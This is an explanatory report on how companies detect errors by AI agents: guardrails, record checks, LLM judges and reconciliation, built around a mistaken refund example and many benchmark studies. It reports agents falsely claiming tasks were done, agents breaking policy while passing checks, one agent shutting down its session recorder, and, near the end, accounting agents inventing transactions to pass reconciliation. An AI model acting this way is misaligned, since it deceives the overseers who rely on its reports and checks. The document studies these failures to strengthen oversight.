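# Controls for AI agent errors in companies: post-execution checks, guardrails and governance, and what they miss

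## What an agent error is and where a control can catch it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and running tools in a loop, together with the software that runs it. Whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read, an agent takes actions, and companies now let agents change customer records, send messages, pay out refunds and run commands on servers. Agents sometimes make mistakes, and these often look like correct actions. For example, an agent might send a payment to the wrong place even though the request is properly formatted, the amount is ordinary and the agent has permission to send it. A plausible mistake is an action like this one, which is well formed, permitted and sensible on its face but wrong for the case at hand.

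Companies use guardrails, post-execution checks and governance to control agent errors. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can block, change or escalate an action before it takes effect. A post-execution check inspects the resulting records, the output or the stored history of the run afterwards. Governance assigns authority, ownership, review, record-keeping and liability for what agents do. Most checks compare two things, such as an amount with a limit, a database row with the value it should hold, or an action with a policy. They miss errors that leave the two in agreement. The errors considered here are unintended; attackers who manipulate an agent and agents that deliberately evade their overseers require other defences.

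### One refund, from decision to repair

Suppose a customer of an online shop has two orders, a $64 kettle (order 1179) and an $86 coffee grinder (order 1182). The customer writes that the kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's AI support agent looks up the account, finds both orders, and refunds the grinder.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the loop behind such an action. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant stored information and proposes an action. A validator checks the proposal, the software executes it, and the result becomes part of the next observation. In the refund case, the first observation is the customer's message. The first action is a lookup, which returns two orders. The second is a tool call, a structured request to another system, with the tool name `issue_refund` and two arguments, order 1182 and $86.

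The model only produces the text of that call. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, parses the text, passes it to the payment system and returns the answer to the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the pair of model and harness, and counts verification and governance among the harness's six functions. Because the harness is separate from the model, a company can build controls around a model that it rents from a vendor and cannot change.

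A trace is the stored sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines it more narrowly and formally as a sequence of calls c₁, c₂, …, cₖ, each with a tool name and arguments, followed by a final message. By that definition, the refund trace is a lookup, a call to `issue_refund`, and the message "I have refunded $86 for order 1182". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. The lookup result influenced the refund by supplying the number 1182, but it gave no reason to choose that order over the other one, and the customer's word "kettle" was a reason against it. No single line of the trace is false, including the final message, but the trace as a whole contains everything needed to spot the mistake.

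The error begins when the model writes order number 1182 instead of 1179 in the refund call. Nobody has lost anything yet. The harness holds the call briefly before it runs, and a guardrail can check whether the order exists, whether it belongs to this customer, and whether $86 is under the agent's limit of, say, $100. The call passes all three checks. The payment system then executes it, $86 leaves the shop's account, and the status of order 1182 changes to "refunded".

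A post-execution check can run seconds later and compare these records with what they should contain. It can catch the error if it derives the expected values from the customer's message, but not if it derives them from the agent's call, because the records match that call. Weeks later, an auditor may draw the case in a sample. Recovery comes last. Restoring the database to an earlier state (a rollback) would bring back the old order status but not the money, so the shop has to charge the customer $86 again, and it still owes $64 for the kettle.

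"After the error" can therefore mean after the wrong decision or after its effect. Guardrails act between the two, while post-execution checks, audits and recovery act after the effect. The time between decision and effect may be only milliseconds, but software can extend it for as long as a company likes, for example by holding a payment until someone approves it. Xu advises basing the delay on how reversible the action is. A read-only lookup can run at once, and looking up the wrong order would have cost the shop nothing, but a payment or a deployment deserves more evidence or a human confirmation.

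### Five kinds of error

The agent that got the refund wrong could also fail in other ways, and a control needs different information to detect different kinds of failure.

| Kind of error | In the refund case | What a control has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid call | The order number is "kettle", or the tool does not exist | The call with the tool's format |
| Unauthorised action | The agent refunds $860, or another customer's order | The call with permissions and limits |
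| False report of completion | The agent writes "refunded" and no refund exists | The message with the payment records |
| Wrong target or value | The agent refunds 1182 instead of 1179 | The call with what the customer asked for |
| Wrong judgement | The agent refunds the right order, but the customer dropped the kettle and the policy covers only damage in transit | The action with the facts and a sound reading of the policy |

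A fixed rule can detect the first two kinds of error from the call and a few stored facts. Detecting the third, which researchers also call false success, requires checking the records. Plausible mistakes are usually of the last two kinds. These are harder to detect because the check requires a comparison with what a customer intended or what a policy means, and companies rarely store either in a form that a rule can use.

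Customer-service tests suggest that wrong values are common. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on τ-bench, a simulation in which agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. The team looked for unauthorised changes, incorrect amounts, skipped identity checks and circumvented policies. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often overall. The sample was small, at 26 tasks. The team had dropped 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Even the people who wrote the test had trouble specifying the right action in advance, and a company that wants to check its agent's judgement has the same trouble.

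*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts failures by when they arise (before, during or after execution) and by where, for instance in an agent's reasoning, its actions, its memory or its decision to stop. This is useful to an engineer who has to repair the system, but less useful for choosing a control. Its action failures include malformed parameters and the choice of the wrong interface. The grinder refund has neither fault, so it would fall under reasoning, a category too broad to point to any particular check. The paper's observation that "task completion does not necessarily imply task success" does apply directly to controls. So does its observation that ordinary log monitoring, which searches for abnormal patterns, is inadequate for failures peculiar to agents, since the log entry for the grinder refund looks like the entry for any correct refund.

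### Why the same request can end in a different action

A shop that discovers the wrong refund will want to run the case again and watch it fail. Often it won't fail. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and lowering it concentrates the probability on the most likely token. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

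*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a toy refund agent that has four possible next steps, each simplified to one token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so more than one run in three starts with something other than the lookup. At a temperature of 0.5, the lookup's share rises to 87%. The software adds each token it draws to the input for all later tokens. A small early difference can therefore lead to a different tool call and a different result, and the two runs can remain different from then on.

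Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the top token every time, which removes the random choice but not all of the variation. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the last digits. When two tokens are nearly tied, as "1179" and "1182" might be, those digits can decide which one is chosen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt may therefore give different text alone and in a batch, even at temperature zero. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

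The retrieved documents, the agent's memory, the list of available tools, the live database and the clock can also change between runs. A faithful replay needs all of these frozen, along with the model version and the decoding settings, and a company that uses a vendor's shared servers usually cannot control the batch. The refund itself also changes the database. Anyone who reruns the case the next morning against the live database will find order 1182 already refunded and only one refundable order left, so the agent will probably pick the kettle, which is correct, even though the cause of the original error is still there.

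Yagubyan measured how much agents vary by running six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, 1,140 runs in all, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments only 0.69. Most of the variation in arguments was harmless, since a search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice", and Yagubyan found no significant link between argument consistency and success. That result should not reassure the shop much, because the tools covered contacts, calendars, email and the like, none of them moved money, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Order numbers are also arguments, and a different order number can mean refunding the wrong order. The study's finding on vague requests seems more likely to apply to the shop. Argument consistency was 0.52 on deliberately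 underspecified tasks and 0.72 on the others. The shop would face a similarly vague request if a customer with two orders wrote "Please refund my order".

Consistent behavior doesn't prove that an agent is right, either. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on real business software, one model scored 0.10 on all three of its runs, while a different model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

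*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured the same thing on a larger scale, with four models answering 200 research questions ten times each. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, 61% were on questions where it took nearly the same path every time and was wrong, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, a much less consistent model. Some of these were grading errors. About 30% of the consistent "wrong" answers to the hardest questions were correct but spelled differently, and the rest were really wrong. If the shop replays its refund from a frozen copy of the database and gets order 1182 again, it has learned that the error is stable.

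### Right once and right every time

The best current measure of the gap between occasional and dependable success comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test of very easy questions. It contains 544 prompts that most people can solve in about a minute, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The team ran each prompt six times on 18 models, then calculated how often a single try is right and how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

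The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Part of this drop is expected, because even a small chance of failure on each try adds up over sixteen tries. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on every run, where retrying doesn't help, and about half came from prompts that it sometimes got right, where retrying can.

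These numbers do not carry over directly to a refund agent. The models answered in one turn without tools, and the exam included only prompts that some earlier model had failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, whereas a support agent mostly reads text, on which the leading models did better. But a support agent also takes many steps, while the exam requires only one. At high volume, even a good single-try rate leaves many errors, since an agent that is right 98% of the time still gets 200 actions wrong in every 10,000.

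### What a check catches, and what it costs

Suppose a check reviews those 10,000 agent actions, 200 of which are wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong actions and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct actions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Recall is the share of real errors that a check flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct actions that it wrongly flags, here 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real errors, here 160 of 650, or about 25%. Staff who review the flagged cases will therefore find nothing wrong in about three out of four. Precision is this low because correct actions outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If the agent improved and made only 100 errors, the same check's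 precision would fall to 14%. With the original 200 errors, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for half the flagged cases to be real errors.

Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the company chooses the score above which it raises an alarm. AUROC measures such a detector without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a random error scores higher than a random correct case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The check above, treated as a score with only two values and with ties counted as half, has an AUROC of 0.875, although its precision is only 25%. AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, even though the reviewers' workload depends on it.

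Mehta's detectors, which flag an answer as doubtful when repeated runs disagree, are a real example. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the detector had a recall of 64%, a precision of 24% and an AUROC of only 0.62. Its precision nearly equals that of the much stronger check in the calculation because almost one in five answers was wrong, and flagging answers at random would have given a precision of about 18%. Asking the models how confident they were worked worse, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 for the three models Mehta tested this way. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on customer-service tasks, but not on general research tasks, so an agent's own confidence is at best an uneven signal.

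A second check may catch some of the 40 errors that the first one leaves. Suppose it also misses 20% of errors. If its misses are independent of the first check's, it catches 32 of the 40 and leaves 8. If both checks miss the same cases, it leaves all 40. The checks' individual recall figures are the same in both situations, so the company cannot use them to tell which situation it is in. The second check also adds false alarms. If these are independent of the first check's and occur at the same 5% rate, the two checks together flag about 955 correct actions instead of 490, and precision drops to 17% even when the misses are independent.

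Two checkers will probably miss some of the same errors. When Mehta took a majority vote over three runs of the same agent, accuracy rose by at most two percentage points. An early wrong step tended to commit the agent to the same wrong answer each time. Using a different vendor's model may help less than hoped. Kelly and colleagues report that in one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while hardly any failed the other three. Across families in which at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs, compared with an expected 43% if each model had failed on prompts at random. Those models were answering questions, not checking another agent's work, so the overlap between two checkers could well be larger or smaller.

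In the refund case, the overlap between checks is clear without statistics. A rule that the order must belong to the customer and a rule that the amount must stay under $100 work as separate checks for many errors. But neither uses the customer's message, so both always miss a refund of the wrong order from the right account. A third rule on the format of the order number would miss it too. A check that compares the word "kettle" in the message with the product name on order 1182 uses different information, so it might catch the 40.

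## Checking the records when an agent says it is finished: the tau2-bench and AppWorld study

A company can check whether its agent has finished a job by reading the agent's last message or by looking at the records the job was supposed to change. In a false success, the agent says the job is done but the records don't match. For example, it tells a customer that a refund is on its way when there is no refund in the payment system. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often false success happens and how well automated checks find it, using stored runs from two benchmarks in which the correct outcome is known.

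### How the benchmarks decide that a run failed

tau2-bench is the successor of the τ-bench customer-service simulation. An agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company, under a written policy and with tools that read and change a database. The people who wrote each task also wrote down its correct outcome. After the conversation, a program compares the final database with the required one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A comparison like this, which looks at the records and ignores what the agent says, is a state check. If the cracked kettle were a tau2-bench task, the required database would show order 1179 refunded and order 1182 untouched. An agent that refunded the grinder would leave both orders in the wrong state and receive 0.

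The reward does not show whether the agent admitted the failure, so Advani sorted the failed runs by their last message, using two lists of phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "refunded $" counted as claims of success, and "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed" as admissions. Runs with only a claim were labelled false successes, those with only an admission honest failures, and those with both or neither ambiguous. The phrase lists matched human labels for 91.5% of the 200 runs that people also labelled.

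These lists cannot distinguish a refund that never happened from a refund of the wrong order. If the agent in the kettle case writes "I have refunded $86 for order 1182", the sentence is true, but the run counts as a false success because the reward is 0 and the message contains "refunded $86". Advani does not report how many false successes were of each kind. The difference matters to a company because checking the payment records would reveal a missing refund but not a misdirected one.

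AppWorld is a benchmark of everyday apps, such as email, payments and shopping, where runs can be labelled without relying on the agent's wording. The agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field, and small test programs then inspect the database. A run is a false success if the agent wrote "success" but the tests fail. Two of the four agent designs in the published data never wrote "fail", so their status field carried no information. Advani excluded both designs, along with runs that stopped without writing a status, leaving 1,879 failed runs.

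### How often agents report success on failed tasks

The tau2-bench data cover 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed: 616 were false successes, 753 were honest failures and 361 were ambiguous. The rates differ greatly between domains.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs | False successes among all runs |
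|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column, which follows from the others, matters most to a company. In the airline and the shop, about one conversation in ten ended with the agent confidently reporting a failed task as finished.

In telecom tasks, unlike the others, the customer can also operate the system involved, for example a phone that needs repair, and can see whether the fix worked. Advani suggests that this independent view keeps false success low, but treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain worked this way and it produced just 15 cases. Evidence from other tasks is consistent with it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software-engineering agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases but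 still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, since they had no comparable feedback.

The share of failures that were false successes also differed by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, Advani found explanations of why the action should have worked, when a database query would have shown whether it had.

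In the filtered AppWorld set, 1,425 of the 1,879 failures (75.8%) were false successes. Across all runs, including those that succeeded, the two agent designs reported success 2,014 times, and 71% of those reports were false. The agents used models that are weak by current standards, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

### Why LLM judges pass failed runs

Many companies have a second language model read the conversation and decide whether the agent did its job. Advani tested five such LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 tau2-bench conversations, split roughly equally among false successes, honest failures and real successes. Each judge was tested under five conditions. In three of them, it also received the full task specification, including the list of correct actions, which the agent had never seen. The AUROC below measures how well a judge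 separated false successes from real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in every condition.

| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.576 |
| The conversation without the agent's last message | 0.640 |
| The conversation and a five-point checklist | 0.576 |
| Only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.605 |
| The conversation, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
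| The conversation and the full task specification | 0.632 |

No score reached 0.65, and several judges did no better than guessing. Advani attributes this to judges treating confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three of the judges rated conversations with phrases such as "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with an admission of failure. Part of that difference is reasonable, since an admission is good evidence that something went wrong. But false and real successes end in the same phrases, so a judge that relies on them cannot tell the two apart.

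Closing language can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640. The judges also made poor use of the information they had. Even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the list of correct actions and only had to compare it with the agent's tool calls, its AUROC was just 0.632.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of tool calls. Advani found that they took long, complex sequences as a sign of completion even when every call only read data. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because all 200 runs were failures, half of them false successes and half honest failures. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored 0.5.

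A larger comparison on tau2-bench, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), confirms this leniency. Im ran 2,160 new conversations in the airline and retail domains, with GPT-4.1 and its smaller version as agents and the smaller version as judge. The judge agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that the state check failed. Running the judge again corrects almost none of these errors, because it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice.

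Im also had two people label 120 of the conversations, so the state check can itself be compared with human judgement. After weighting to represent all 2,160 conversations, the judge passed work that the humans rejected in 40% of conversations and failed work that they accepted in 2%. The state check passed rejected work in 7% and failed accepted work in 11%. It was much closer to human judgement, but it sometimes failed acceptable work, perhaps because a task's answer key allowed only one of several good outcomes. Some of Advani's 616 false successes may be correct work that received a reward of 0 for the same reason.

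### A text classifier that ranks conversations for review

Advani also trained a much simpler detector. It counts words and word pairs in a conversation, gives more weight to those that are rare in other conversations, and passes the weighted counts to a set of small decision trees. It takes about a millisecond per conversation, whereas a judge takes about four seconds. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the training and test conversations could come from the same tasks, and 0.83 when the test conversations came only from new tasks. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

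Suppose reviewers can look at 10% of conversations. Picking the most suspicious tenth, the classifier found 72% of the false successes with a precision of 50%, while the best judge found 13% with a precision of 58%. The judge seems to win on precision, but the two numbers come from different mixtures of conversations. Recall times the share of errors must equal precision times the share flagged, so the share of errors in each test was

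classifier: 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72 ≈ 7%

judge: 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13 ≈ 45%

Flagging conversations at random in the judge's test would have had a precision of 45%. The judge's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the real successes. If only 7% of conversations were false successes, as in the classifier's test, the judge would still find 13% of them, but its precision would drop to about 11%. The classifier does outperform the judge, and its advantage in precision is larger than the published comparison suggests.

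The 72% is probably somewhat optimistic for a different reason. Together with the classifier's recall of 51% at a 5% flag rate and 89% at a 20% flag rate, it implies an AUROC of at least 0.9, which the classifier reached only on tasks that also appeared in its training data. A shop that receives the same few requests every day may come close to that performance, but one that changes its products or policies should expect less.

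The classifier also does worse in a new domain, with an AUROC of about 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the other way round. Training a simpler linear version on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised its AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83, but someone who knows the right outcomes has to label those examples. Advani's AppWorld classifier scored higher, at 0.95, but it separated false successes from honest failures, which the agent's own status field already does.

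Even at its best, the classifier only ranks conversations for review. Among 10,000 conversations with 700 false successes, it would flag 1,000, of which about 500 would be false successes, and miss about 200 others. It flags conversations that resemble earlier failures without checking the payment records, so a person still has to open the records to find out whether the refund exists.

### What a company can check without an answer key

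The state check works in tau2-bench because the people who wrote the task invented the customer, so they know what the customer wants and what the policy allows. A real shop has to work out the right end state from the customer's message, the order history and the policy, which is the job it gave the agent. Software that could do this correctly for every message would make the agent unnecessary.

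A live service can still compare the agent's claim with the records. When the agent writes that it has refunded $86, a program can search the payment system for an $86 refund to that customer since the conversation began. This check catches claimed refunds that never happened. It needs no answer key, and it needs a language model at most to extract the amount from the message.

The check must query the records independently of the agent, because the reply to a tool call can be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item bought on Amazon. The researchers made the website show a false confirmation. The agent accepted it and declared the task finished without opening the order's status page, which would have shown that no return existed.

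Im's study included an almost equally simple check of whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. In the human-labelled sample, agents had made 11 changes that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the airline's rules protected. This check caught all 11. The judges built on the small model approved 10 or 11 of them, even when given the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, approved 6 without the policy. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 but also rejected most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

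The simple check used the benchmark's key to determine whether a change to the records was due. A shop cannot determine this from the type of request, since some refund requests deserve a refund and others don't. The check also ignores the content of the change. The human labellers found 53 conversations in which the decision to change the records or leave them alone was wrong. The simple check caught 24 of these, and the full state check caught 40.

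Applied to the kettle, the three checks give these results:

| Check | The agent reports a refund that does not exist | The agent refunds the grinder | The agent refunds a kettle that the customer dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim against the payment records | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Whether a refund was due against whether one exists | Caught | Missed | Caught only if someone has established that none was due |
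| Whole database against the required database | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Companies can move down this table where they can state the right result in advance. *OpenComputer* (2026) tests agents on desktop software. Its programs for inspecting the application's final state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge agreed on 95. Bookkeeping also has expected values to check against, because a ledger must match a bank statement that the agent did not write.

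When nobody can write such a program, a judge with access to the systems does better than one that only reads. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let judges run searches, query databases and open documents before deciding. This raised their F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. A judge may look up the wrong record, and it still has to decide what the record should contain.

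### Newer agents and newer judges

The successors to the models in Advani's study fail less often. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 16 models on 618 AppWorld tasks. For each model, the share of all runs that ended in a false success is its failure rate multiplied by the share of failed runs that it reported as successes.

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs reported as successes | False successes among all runs |
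|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.4% | 62% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.2% | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.6% | 85% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 95% | 39% |

The best agents produce far fewer false successes, mainly because they fail less often. When they do fail, they still usually claim success, so their last message remains poor evidence that the task was done. The tasks were also tidy, but in one variant the researchers made a write return an error that did not show whether it had gone through, as happens when a payment service times out. The share of runs in which an agent claimed too much then rose from 27% to 40%, averaged over the 16 models.

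Other recent tests separate the kinds of false claim that Advani's labels combine. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a simulated workplace, counts cases in which an agent claims completion without having acted at all. These made up 27.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's attempts, and no other model exceeded 15%. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers review jobs that require an agent to read a set of files. Agents left at least one required file unread in 68% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or failed to mention the unread files. A database comparison would miss this because reading changes no records, but a log of the files the agent opened would show which ones it skipped.

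Better instructions reduce false claims after a visible error. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and a failed tool call and asked for a reply. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of replies. An instruction to be transparent lowered this to 9.3%, and a form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action lowered it to 0.8%. In the three models tested first, almost all the false reports followed pressure for a definite answer or a request to hide the failure. With neutral requests, the rate was near zero. The form would not have helped with the grinder, because that tool call succeeded and the agent could have entered a genuine receipt as evidence.

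Some newer judges also do much better than Advani's, four of which date from early 2025 or before. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the best judges reached an AUROC of about 0.92 at deciding whether web agents had succeeded on 292 expert-labelled runs. This test was probably easier because it covered every kind of failure, including those that an agent admits or that are obvious from its steps. Advani's 0.64 measures only how well a judge separates false successes from real ones. The same newer judges did poorly at noticing unintended side effects, with F1 scores between 0.27 and 0.34 for the general-purpose language models.

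A judge that works well today may also get worse as the agent improves. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave judges software patches from 35 coding agents. The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from more capable agents, even among patches for the same task, probably because a stronger agent's mistakes look more like correct work. A company therefore cannot assume that its judge's measured error rate still holds after the agent is upgraded.

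### Correct records reached by breaking procedure

In Li's customer-service test, one judge preferred the agent that scored nine points lower on the state check, because the judge penalised a procedural habit that the state check ignores. Whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the procedure matters. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the right $64 for the kettle but skips the identity check, or falsely tells the customer that the shop refunds every breakage. The state check would still pass, because the database contains exactly what it should.

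Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success and looked for it in τ-bench runs that had received full reward. They had GPT-5 judge whether the agent in each run met six criteria: it obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of these runs failed at least one criterion, depending on the model and the domain. When only runs that met all six counted as successes, GPT-5's success rate as a retail agent fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral Large 3's as an airline agent fell from 40% to 9%.

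The range covers faults of very different severity. Some agents took actions that the policy forbade, while others invented a flight detail or misquoted a rule, and any single fault disqualifies a run. Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. The judge's precision was therefore high, but its recall is unknown, because checking flagged runs does not reveal how many faults the judge missed.

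Two differences may explain why this judge did better than Advani's best-informed judges, which also had the transcript and the correct outcome. The judge in Cao and colleagues' study had the policy as well, and it answered narrow questions, many of which required only comparing two passages, such as what the agent and the policy each said about refunds. Advani's judges had to give one verdict on the whole job. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes also chose narrow questions because they are easier to judge. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), they gave judges between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), instead of a general question about sensitive information. The institutes still found gaps in the automated judging.

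The two institutes tested three agents on 12 routine office and service tasks, without any attacker. No agent was fully correct and safe throughout, and agents often completed a task while opening records they did not need or sending information to the wrong people. A state check of the customer database would miss both errors, since neither changes a customer record. It would also miss damage outside the records it compares. *Locating Hidden Failures* describes one run in which an agent deleted its environment's installed software packages and another in which an agent shut down the program recording its session, with the task still scored as solved.

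## Reconciling the accounts: agents that close a company's books

Few companies have known correct answers to check their agents' work against, but bookkeepers have long had a partial substitute in reconciliation, which means comparing two independently kept records and explaining every difference. A company records its transactions in a ledger, and its bank keeps its own record of the company's account. The two should agree, apart from payments still in transit. Reconciliation is therefore a state check whose expected value comes from an outside party. In an example from Lightbody (2025), the books show $50,000 and the bank shows $42,000, so somebody has probably made a mistake.

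Companies usually reconcile their accounts at the end of each month, when they close the books by entering the last transactions and settling the figures for that month's reports. Agents can now do much of this work, and reconciliation catches some of their errors.

### Errors that leave the books balanced

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into at least two accounts, with equal total debits and credits. When a shop pays $1,200 for software, its bookkeeper debits that amount to the software expense account and credits it to the bank account. A trial balance lists the balance of every account and totals the debits and credits. If the bookkeeper had entered only the bank credit, credits would exceed debits by $1,200. Accounting software generally refuses one-sided entries, so an agent that uses it will mostly make errors that a trial balance cannot expose.

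| Error | Example | Trial balance | Bank reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent never enters a $900 supplier bill | Missed | Missed until the shop pays the bill |
| Wrong account | The agent enters web hosting, a cost of sales, as office software | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong period | The agent enters a year's subscription as one month's expense | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong principle | The agent enters a delivery van as an expense instead of an asset | Missed | Missed |
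| Errors that cancel | The agent enters one receipt and one payment $90 too high each | Missed | Caught only by comparing individual transactions |

Suppose the $1,200 is a subscription for the whole year, paid on 1 January. The correct entry moves $1,200 from the bank account to an asset account called prepaid expenses. At the end of each month, the bookkeeper moves $100 from there to software expense. If an agent instead records the whole payment as a January expense, it still credits the bank account with $1,200, so debits equal credits and the ledger matches the bank statement. But January's expense is $1,200 instead of $100, so that month's profit is $1,100 too low. Profit in each of the next eleven months is $100 too high. The errors cancel out by the end of December, so a check of the year's total profit would not find them either.

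Accrual accounting assigns income and expenses to the period they belong to, regardless of when the money moves. Lightbody explains that companies accept the extra difficulty because a healthy-looking bank balance can hide trouble, as when a company has $50,000 in the bank but owes three overdue payments of $25,000 each. The drawback is that companies can no longer check all of their books against the bank balance.

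### How models passed the checks in AccountingBench

Penrose, which sells accounting software, tested whether models could keep a real company's books month after month. It published the test, AccountingBench, in summer 2025 as *Can LLMs Do Accounting?* Penrose used a year of data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' books with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

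Members of the Penrose team described the design in a discussion on frontpage, a site that copies Hacker News threads. Each model received the company's list of accounts, eight months of earlier transactions as examples, and tools for querying the database and running code. The team cleared the model's context every month, but the model could look up its earlier decisions. The model had to compare ledger balances with the closing balances on the statements and identify the transactions that explained any difference, such as payouts that had not yet arrived.

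After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's, according to Penrose's results quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025). Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Lee reports in *AI In Accounting* that some models could not close even one month. Penrose ran each model three times and charted the run with the best final accuracy, so a typical run was probably worse.

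The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. Penrose found that they sometimes invented transactions, or pulled in unrelated ones, until the numbers added up. One agent that was struggling with sign errors wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Accountants call an unsupported entry like this a plug, and some people also use plugs for amounts too small to matter. Penrose had told the models not to game the checks. A team member said on frontpage that the instruction reduced the behaviour at first, but that the models eventually ignored it.

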